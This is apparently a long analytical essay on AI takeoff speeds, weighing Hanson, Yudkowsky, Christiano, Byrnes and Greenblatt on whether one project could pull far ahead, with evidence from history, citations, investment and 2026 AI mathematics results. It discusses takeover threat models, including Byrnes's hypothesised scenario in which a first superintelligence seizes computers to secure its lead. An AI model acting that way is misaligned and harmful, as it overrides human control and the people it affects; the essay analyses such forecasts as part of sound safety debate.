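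Both replies make it plausible that AI could go far beyond human ability, but they give much less support to the idea of a single winner. Exact copying of skills is one of the advantages Hanson excluded because every AI developer would have it. It is reasonable to expect further thresholds, but the comparison with chimpanzees no longer supports this much if culture explains most of the difference between their abilities and ours.

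The culture explanation is also incomplete, because something in the brain had to change before language was possible. Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that chimpanzees can't work as scientists even in a world full of human knowledge. He suggests that even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. Hanson answered that many humans can't do top-level science either, and nobody concludes that those people lack a special piece of architecture. Chimpanzees seem clever enough for simpler jobs but won't take orders, like most animals that people have failed to domesticate.

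Disobedience plausibly explains why chimpanzees don't stack shelves, but not why they can't learn algebra. Individual human and chimpanzee brains clearly differ in ways that matter for abstract thought, so culture can't fully explain the gap in ability. It remains unclear how large the difference between the brains is, and whether it came from one change or hundreds.

Hanson prefers to compare AI with farming and industry, where latecomers also made large gains. His post *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the precedent that suits it. The complaint also applies to the comparison with chimpanzees. It is better to ask, as Yudkowsky recommends, what caused the outcome in each case and whether the same cause would operate in AI.

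One reason chimpanzees never caught up with humans is that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Hanson pointed this out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains", which the two reprint in their book. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, so the innovation could spread only as humans did. Ideas, however, spread among humans by imitation. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't install an AI's improved mental algorithms in their own heads either. Hanson then asked why other AIs wouldn't soon acquire them, and called this the key point that Yudkowsky still had to argue. The history of apes can't settle this question, because rival laboratories, unlike chimpanzees, can try to copy an innovation by hiring the discoverer's staff, reading its papers and experimenting with its products.

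## Hanson's and Christiano's case for many small improvements

Hanson argues that AI, like most technologies, advances through a very large number of modest improvements, and that no single team is likely to find more than a small share of them. If he is right, a leading project usually won't have a great insight for rivals to copy. Christiano makes a similar forecast for a different reason. People invest in a technology as soon as it becomes valuable, so he expects them to have found most of the large gains by the time it could transform the world.

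### Hanson's five reasons

In 2011 Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of thought are rare. The most widely supported reason comes from research on economic and technical innovation. As he summarised it on Overcoming Bias, most of the value comes from many small innovations. Innovations that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer than narrow ones, and they usually need many small supporting innovations before they work. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it at once would be an extreme case of these rare, broad innovations. He adds that innovations come from a technology's many builders and users, which puts a small closed project at a disadvantage.

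In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of locomotives. He recalled a chart of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. The line wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total rise. That fits AI Impacts' finding that large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in its historical trends.

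Hanson expects some large ideas, but a fundamental insight usually needs so many small ones to make it work that its benefits arrive gradually. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the fundamental insight, since neither it nor the small ideas would have achieved much alone. But a team that has the large idea without the many small ones doesn't have much of a lead yet.

Hanson also argues from the history of growth. Whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, rather than immediately making it larger, and he thinks farming and industry worked in the same way. Suppose a population that doubles every 1,000 years begins to double every 100. After a decade it is only about 6% larger than it would have been, but after 1,000 years it is 512 times larger. Hanson infers that each transition improved the way innovations spread, so any change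 in the brain must mainly have helped people to pass on ideas. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever starts such a transition gains much at once, but a weaker reason to think that large advances are rare, since on his account three of them transformed the world.

The other three reasons concern AI itself. Older researchers commonly say that proposals for new architectures nearly always rearrange old concepts. This is informal testimony, and rearranging old concepts can still bring a large gain.

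Hanson also cites Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build CYC, a huge store of facts and rules about the everyday world. Hanson admitted that CYC still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content, different content or another format. Language models have since provided some support for Lenat's view, because they owe much of their ability to the amount of text they train on. But they learn from that text through a general method, whereas people had to enter CYC's knowledge by hand, so content can't fully explain their ability.

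Finally, Hanson argued that most AI successes come when computing gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, and that recent ones came from combining many small contributions. He pointed to Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and to the Google researcher Peter Norvig's case that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories. The emphasis on computing has held up well, but it only partly supports Hanson's view. If hardware matters more than insight, a brilliant small team is less likely to take over the world, but a very large company might still pull ahead by buying far more computing than its rivals.

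Hanson concluded that superintelligent machines will owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing, and only in small part to general architecture. In 2019 he described intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them not fully general. He also named evidence that could change his mind, such as a big innovation that greatly improved a system's performance, or an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

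### Citations as a test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to check whether machine learning is an exception. Larger advances attract more citations than small ones, so if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

Hanson relied on a paper in *Science* about how citations vary between papers. The study divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, so a paper with 40 citations in a field that averages 10 counts the same as one with 200 in a field that averages 50. After this adjustment, most disciplines fall on the same curve, which is close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like everything else, but his post on Overcoming Bias contains no count of machine learning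 papers. He thought the data to test this already existed, even for the claim that the field had become lumpy only in the previous five years.

A day or so later, Hanson himself raised the possibility that the similarity between disciplines could also mean that citations are a poor measure of lumpiness. Suppose three advances in one field improve performance by 1%, 2% and 3%, and three in another improve it by 1%, 10% and 1,000%. If researchers cite papers according to their rank within the field, both fields will produce the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before believing it. By 2019 he allowed that it might vary "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't show.

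Another difficulty is that, in the *Science* paper's own model, a paper becomes more likely to gain citations as it collects them, so some papers are famous partly because they were already famous. A useful dataset can also collect thousands of citations without improving anyone's methods. A very unequal distribution of citations in machine learning would be some evidence of lumpiness, but an ordinary one would be only weak evidence against it. Hanson suggested that the value of patents might be a more direct measure, and asked whether patent values are more unequal in computer science than elsewhere.

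### When rare advances dominate

Even when most innovations are small, they may or may not provide most of the value. In a field with a heavy tail, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, they don't. The table shows three imaginary fields in which the sizes of advances follow a lognormal curve. The fields differ only in how widely the sizes vary. The left-hand column measures this by comparing a fairly large advance (larger than 84% of the others) with the median one.

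| Fairly large advance compared with the median | Share of total gain from the top 1% | From the top 10% | From the smaller half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 7.4× | 37% | 76% | 2% |
| 20× | 75% | 96% | 0.1% |

In all three fields the typical advance is small. Hanson's description fits the top row, but in the bottom row the largest 1% of advances account for three quarters of the gain. Someone who studied 50 random advances from that field would have about a 60% chance of missing all of the top 1%, and would probably conclude that progress came from many small improvements. With an even heavier tail, a single advance can contribute more than all the others combined.

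The argument from innovation research is seriously limited because the research mostly covers ordinary industries and would be least likely to include the advances that matter most for takeoff. Hanson accepts that particular big innovations supplied much of the value in a few historical cases, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. Yudkowsky thinks AI resembles those cases. The usual pattern of many small improvements is a good reason to start with a low probability that one insight will dominate AI, but it doesn't justify a probability close to zero.

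Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Hanson imagines that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If one discovery will bring it, there is a 0.5% chance of that discovery every year, including next year. If it instead takes 100 successive steps averaging two years each, and the length of each step is as unpredictable as the date of the single discovery, the total will probably be between 180 and 220 years, and an arrival next year is practically impossible. The calculation supports Hanson's advice to wait only if the estimated distance is right. In 2019 he thought AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

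### One large system or many services

Even with small innovations, AI could become concentrated if one system or company had to perform most of the tasks. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) considers this possibility in response to a report by the technology researcher Eric Drexler. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation, planning and testing, often from separate firms. He expects each service to be too narrow to have any reason to take over the world, and he treats learning how to do a task as a separate service from doing it.

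The danger in this picture is that a single system that does a very wide range of tasks might be more efficient. Hanson compares that worry to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. In research on "make versus buy", economists have studied why this doesn't generally happen. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient, which keeps firms smaller.

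Hanson therefore advises people who fear giant AI companies to remove the other things that favour large firms. These include pools of shared patents, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them. New network industries also often lack common-carrier rules, which would require a network's owner to serve every customer.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected to Drexler's report because, in deep learning, systems that learn a whole task at once tend to beat systems with carefully separated parts. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services. Hanson thought it a vast exaggeration to infer from this that much more capable systems would have little internal structure.

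Evidence so far supports Shah on the range of tasks, since one language model can now translate, write programs and plan projects. But several companies sell such models, so this range has not led to a single supplier.

Ability and market share may still be more concentrated than Hanson expects. In a group discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues held in autumn 2021, Carl Shulman said that data on market shares and lead times suggest a lead of months to a few years for the most advanced technology. In winner-take-all technology markets, he expected a few leading firms and often a clearly dominant one. He had long argued with Hanson, whose forecasts he thought spread ability and market share too evenly. A dominant firm with a one-year lead would fall far short of a foom, though a year's lead matters much more when the whole field is moving quickly.

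### Christiano's argument from investment

Christiano set out his argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and defended it against Yudkowsky in online conversations in 2021. He believes that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do that work. His argument doesn't require innovation to come in many small improvements in every field.

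Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss a passage from the essay that applies this to AI. Suppose a laboratory raises $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano would ask why nobody had raised $5 billion six months earlier for a slightly worse AI, which could have earned enormous profits in the meantime. If somebody did, the new system is one more small improvement in a busy industry, and its makers have close rivals. If nobody did, either the worse AI would have been nearly worthless or every investor overlooked it. Christiano thinks both are unlikely for a technology this valuable.

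Competition also uses up the easy gains. A single project often improves suddenly when someone tells its engineers about a standard technique they had missed, but the best projects in a crowded field have already adopted such techniques. Large jumps should therefore be more common in neglected fields. Christiano attributes the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to this kind of neglect, since individual programmers had set the standard until a large laboratory took an interest. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he estimated that DeepMind's Go programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

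Christiano estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected trillions before AI became transformative. His argument requires spending to rise gradually. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent only $100 billion on this research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano's best-known forecast is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten. Gradual progress could still be very fast. In the most extreme scenario that Christiano found plausible, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and then doubles in six months, then three,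 and so on. If the times kept halving, the six-month doubling and all later ones would fit within a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggests.

Christiano uses the same reasoning to answer the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so a small change could improve those abilities enormously. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products and no sales department, whose sales leap when it creates one. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early.

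Yudkowsky replied that a brain evolved for making handaxes can also design nuclear plants, so designs with this breadth exist and an AI project could stumble on one. Christiano's answer works well for abilities that developers already measure and try to improve, but it gives less assurance about abilities nobody is testing for.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky denies that a slightly worse version of a technology must be valuable. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, he wrote, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". He couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. He claims that something can contain nearly all the necessary technology and have almost none of the effect, as chimpanzees do.

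The Wright brothers are an awkward example, because they had flown gliders for several years before they added an engine. Christiano objected instead that the Flyer itself had little practical value. Aeroplanes had to improve enormously before they mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. The low value of early aeroplanes also explains why so few people were trying to build one. Christiano found the atomic bomb harder to dismiss and called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI, though it was a long and expensive project in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

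Yudkowsky also thinks that investors often miss the most important path. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", a discoverable truth that few people know. If Christiano is right, nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky sees little sign that the world directs its money so well. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was building a similar system. He adds that if investors acted early on every valuable opportunity, factories for the new vaccines would have been ready before Covid-19.

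This is a better objection than the one about prototypes, because heavy spending on AI in general doesn't guarantee that anyone is funding a particular neglected idea. But it gives no reason to expect that such an idea exists, or that it would have a large effect. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky said in the group discussion that Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology and that, as far as he could tell, none had come close to achieving them. Karnofsky couldn't see how to give AI more than a 5% chance of this kind of jump without also believing a great many start-ups' promises to revolutionise their industries.

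Even a crowded industry can have a clear leader. Yudkowsky's example was the chipmaker TSMC, which was ahead although its competitors were also investing billions. Christiano estimated that Nvidia's AI chips sold for about ten times what they cost to make, and he expected competitors to erode that margin, yet Nvidia kept its dominant position for years afterwards. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against sudden jumps than against lasting leads.

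### Which comparisons count

Yudkowsky's broader complaint is that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry with a smooth graph. He predicted that someone could make nuclear weapons look like business as usual by measuring destruction per dollar. AI Impacts found something close to this for the cost of early bombs. Christiano answered that he hadn't cherry-picked his examples. He said people had looked at every technology they could find, and the trend he used for Go came from a report that predated AlphaGo. He asked for examples of sudden impact other than nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the exchange, Yudkowsky's examples included humans, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

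Alexander thought both men were trying to avoid "reference class tennis" and that neither entirely succeeded. This criticism applies more strongly to a single favourite comparison, such as chimpanzees or the Industrial Revolution, than to a broad survey, although whoever makes the survey must still choose what to measure.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether a survey of past technologies could be relevant. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. To estimate how much more the bomb could destroy, they should study the physics, because they would learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings. Likewise, he argued, the power of the first general AI depends on how intelligence works. Shah agreed that detailed knowledge should override the historical average, but he thought the average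 was the right place to start. If one technology in twenty had made a comparable jump, he would start at a probability of about 5% and adjust it when he learned something specific about AI. He had not yet seen anything that made AI more like new physics than like a larger version of existing systems.

Shah's approach seems right, since Bensinger's argument shows only that better evidence could exist. It also shows that Yudkowsky would need a specific reason to think that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

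Christiano repeatedly offered to bet Yudkowsky on nearer events, but they had trouble finding a disagreement because both expected most short-term trends to continue. They eventually recorded a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later said they had left it unclear whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year.

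Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so he deserves some credit. But the result is better evidence of how fast AI progresses than of how lumpy that progress is. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any problem AI had solved.

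Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky differed most over how much remained to be discovered. Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent of the Wright Flyer in AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and that what remained was a long process of scaling and refinement. He saw no "core of generality" that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lacked, and expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level. Yudkowsky thought large insights were still missing, and expected GPT-3's successors to need at least one major change in architecture before reaching human level.

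## The claim that general AI still needs a new paradigm

Some researchers think AI's recent progress is poor evidence about takeoff, because present methods will never reach general AI however much they improve. They expect a new paradigm, a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm, to replace large language models. If they are right, the decisive insight hasn't been found yet, and one team might find it suddenly.

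Byrnes (2025) sets out this view in detail in *Foom & Doom 1*. He predicts that a small group will turn an obscure line of research into superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a week. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. In June 2025 he guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed with him and expected language models to progress smoothly to superintelligence.

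### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes believes a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" lets a mind work out an unfamiliar subject for itself. He thinks language models lack this core, so developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and labour. To produce an AI that can run a restaurant, they might collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. People learn to run restaurants without either. About eight billion people share nearly the same brain design, and they can take up industrial design or learn to steer a remote-controlled robot without anyone redesigning their brains.

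Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts random and learns from experience. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small, and human ancestors had little evolutionary time to improve on the ape brain. Nobody can yet explain how the cortex works, so he infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

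The genome limits how long the instructions can be, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find. Human DNA has about three billion letters. One per cent of that, at two bits a letter, is about 7.5 megabytes, or as much text as ten novels. That is far smaller than a trained language model, but large enough to hold an algorithm with many parts. Researchers may also have found some of those parts. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, writes that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

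Christiano would ask why nobody has found something so valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme, but he points to a few discoveries that came late, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was still unproved in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize, and he sees no reason to assume that a proof must be complicated.

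### A short step on cheap hardware

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI of human ability at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take at most a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would finish in about 23 days, close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. He bases the estimate on his views about what the brain computes, and nobody can test it until somebody builds such a system.

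Byrnes also expects that it will take very little research to get from a system that does anything impressive to superintelligence. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, so ten people might need three years at most. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, so most of the difficulty would come before anyone noticed the system. If it could reach human level this way, it could keep improving with more neurons, more speed and more copies.

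Self-improvement is not the main cause of this foom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of AI progress as the effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of making further gains. Yudkowsky expects the effort to rise sharply once AI does the research, whereas Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall sharply once somebody has the right algorithm. Byrnes thinks the critical period will already be over by the time such an AI is an excellent researcher.

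### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that even a completely different method would probably take between six months and a few years to pass through the human range, with some chance of it taking closer to a decade. He doesn't insist that language models will reach superintelligence.

A simple core can still take years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, yet today's models took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks considerably more complicated than a language model. Byrnes answers that people tend to overstate the brain's complexity.

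Greenblatt expects weaker versions to appear first and to run on much larger machines. For example, somebody might discover a brain-like algorithm that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match a top expert. A company with a big data centre could use it straight away, and researchers would spend the following years making it more efficient. He thinks a big cluster would train a system able to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence.

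Byrnes responds by asking what bottleneck would let the new method do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Neuroscientists have also written perhaps 100,000 detailed papers on the brain, which should help anyone who gets stuck once the broad outline is clear. Greenblatt thinks the bottleneck would be efficiency.

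Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's programs for the board game Go that ten times the compute raised playing strength by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the world champion is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, so it took roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI systems that match top human experts more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. A gain of 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times the compute, and even a rich company would need time to get that much.

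Greenblatt's third objection is that developers could combine the new method with language models, or at least train it on the same text, to get useful results earlier and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes replies by imagining a woman, Alice, whose brain has a module that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say in the same situation. He argues that the module would hinder her understanding, because when Bob says something puzzling she should ask what he means rather than repeat him. But Greenblatt had something less crude than this copying in mind. Language models that train on miscellaneous computer code get better at many other things, and people also absorb a lot from one another without noticing.

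Greenblatt has the stronger argument in this last exchange. Alice shows that reflexive copying can be harmful, but developers could use human text in any way that helped, and they would have strong commercial reasons to look for one.

Another commenter added that evolution found the brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful, so partial versions should work too. Someone replied by comparing copying the brain to taking a steam engine apart and copying the pieces. The engine developed gradually from cruder machines, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. The reply is fair, but it holds only if researchers copy the brain piece by piece without building cruder working systems along the way.

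### Learning from little data

Others describe what is missing more narrowly. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI systems lack sample efficiency, the ability to become competent from few examples. He estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour meets about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, but that is the top of his range. At 20 trillion tokens, it would be 100,000-fold.

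One objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model's weights, so people must do that learning within their own lives. Another objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Counting this sensory input raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and could shrink the gap to about a thousandfold. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this input and are no less intelligent, so Patel doubts that it explains the gap.

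Larger models learn more from each token, so it might seem that scale will close the gap. Patel uses a well-known scaling law, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, to argue that it can't. The law gives a model's loss as

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a compute budget between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the size of the data term. An infinitely large model would reduce the parameter term to zero. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its old value, and this would allow the developer to use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Even infinite size therefore saves less than a factor of ten.

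The calculation is a good argument against closing the gap by size alone, but the remedy may not be one deep insight, because better methods can change the constants and exponents in the law. A million-fold gap is about 20 doublings, which researchers could in principle achieve one at a time.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, disputes the size of the gap. Patel and others contrast the few dozen hours a teenager spends learning to drive with the enormous amount of training self-driving cars need. The post replies that the teenager already has years of general experience and needs only some final adjustment. Byrnes agreed in a comment that the comparison is unfair without accounting for that experience. Patel had tried to account for it by counting all 16 years of the teenager's life, and still estimated the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.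 He adds that even after pretraining, language models need hundreds of human experts to supply examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without needing 100 professors to teach it.

A related ability is continual learning, which means improving on the job from one's own experience. Patel had argued in an earlier essay that general AI was unlikely to arrive soon because AI lacked this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical about the pace of progress.

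Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a 2024 Turing Award laureate, argued in 2026 that imitation is unlikely to lead to genuinely new scientific discoveries because it recombines what people already know. He wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

### The predictions in December 2026

| Prediction | State of play |
|---|---|
| Byrnes, June 2025: language models will remain research aids, like search engines or code libraries | Overtaken in mathematics |
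| Byrnes, June 2025: they will never found a company and build it to $1 billion a year without human help | Standing |
| Byrnes, June 2025: the new paradigm will probably take 5 to 25 years | Falls due between 2030 and 2050 |
| Sutton, 2026: imitation is unlikely to produce new science | Hard to maintain for language models as a whole |
| Patel, June 2026: demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 | Falls due in 2028 |

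On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded at least partly on about 9%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*,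 found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

Sceptics had already begun to call such results limited. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divided them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Counterexamples soon became a minority of the results. They account for 21% of OpenAI's 372 problems, and djbinder found that they made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones.

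New uses of known techniques are still common. One of OpenAI's papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip. The paper shows that none of them lie in the outer quarter of the strip. Its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

But human mathematicians work in much the same way. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recalls the saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. He found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". If recombination can settle questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, then describing AI's work as recombination no longer identifies much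 of a limit.

Sutton could reply that these models also learn by reinforcement, so their success doesn't vindicate imitation. But Byrnes (2026) estimates in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that even if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. Even that small contribution could still matter a great deal. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will almost never solve it, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about 36% of the time. So either imitation contributes far more to new mathematics than Sutton expected, or language models have already acquired some of what he thought they lacked.

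In 2026 Byrnes still held his main claim, that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. In August he suggested that mathematicians who read an AI's proof usually fit it into concepts they already have. Human mathematics took 200 years to get from the beginnings of number theory to its most advanced modern theories, and he doesn't see language models building anything on that scale. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out later and is a harder case for him, because Alpöge released it without a conventional paper. It is too early to know whether the proof contains new concepts or is just very long.

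Both a human and an AI contributed to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude therefore contributed more than a search engine does. OpenAI's results needed less guidance, since its model produced most of them by a standard procedure.

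None of this tests whether AI can learn from little data. The models had trained on an enormous mathematical literature, and in mathematics a computer can check an answer. Programming also has plenty of training material and checkable answers, and AI agents now program for hours unattended, often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Running a company for years would be a better test of learning on the job. A reader complained that hardly any human could pass Byrnes's billion-dollar version of that test. Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example of something AI obviously couldn't do yet, not as a definition of general AI.

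He finds it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete forecasts, which weakens his position. He is confident that language models won't wipe out humanity, develop technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure about anything short of that, so language models could come to do most intellectual work without clearly proving him wrong.

### A new paradigm without a foom

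Even if general AI needs a new paradigm, it could arrive gradually. Early versions might be weak and expensive, as Greenblatt expects, or the missing piece might be an addition to language models that companies improve year by year. Byrnes's short step also becomes less dramatic as language models get better. Nobody will pay much attention to the new method until it can do something language models can't, and every advance in language models raises that threshold. By then, people would already have very capable systems that they could use to study the new AI, compete with it or defend against it.

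Language models may discover the new paradigm themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to help with the search but doubted they would find it on their own. He wasn't sure this mattered, since he was mainly worried about what would come afterwards. But it does affect who gets there first. If finding the algorithm takes millions of AI-run experiments, the advantage shifts from a small, obscure group to the companies with the most computing power, which already watch one another closely.

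Progress could also continue before anyone finds the missing ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI researchers with poor sample efficiency would take longer at every stage, perhaps 50% longer, but each stage could still be shorter than the last. If the stages would otherwise take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, the whole series would take 36 months instead of 24.

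The cheap hardware in Byrnes's forecast makes a lasting lead harder to explain. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once they know the method, and he says the researchers now looking for it publish openly. A single winner would have to keep the final steps secret or finish before anyone could repeat them. Byrnes thinks the first such AI might secure its lead by seizing computers and using them to seize more. That is possible if the last stage takes a week, but if it takes two years, rivals who have read the same papers and can afford the same chips have plenty of time to catch up.

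## AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero as early tests

AlexNet (2012) and AlphaGo Zero (2017) are useful early cases for testing these forecasts. Christiano compares AlexNet to the Wright Flyer, and Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. For each, it helps to ask how much was new, how far results jumped, and how soon others caught up.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each program had five guesses at the main object in a photograph, out of 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed with all five on 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2%. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had missed on 28.2% and 25.8%, so AlexNet's improvement equaled more than four years of progress at that pace. Part of the margin came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two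 of which had also trained on extra images. A single network missed on 18.2%.

AlexNet's main methods were decades old. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. Kunihiko Fukushima published a forerunner in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. LeCun used backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton had helped to popularise that method in 1986.

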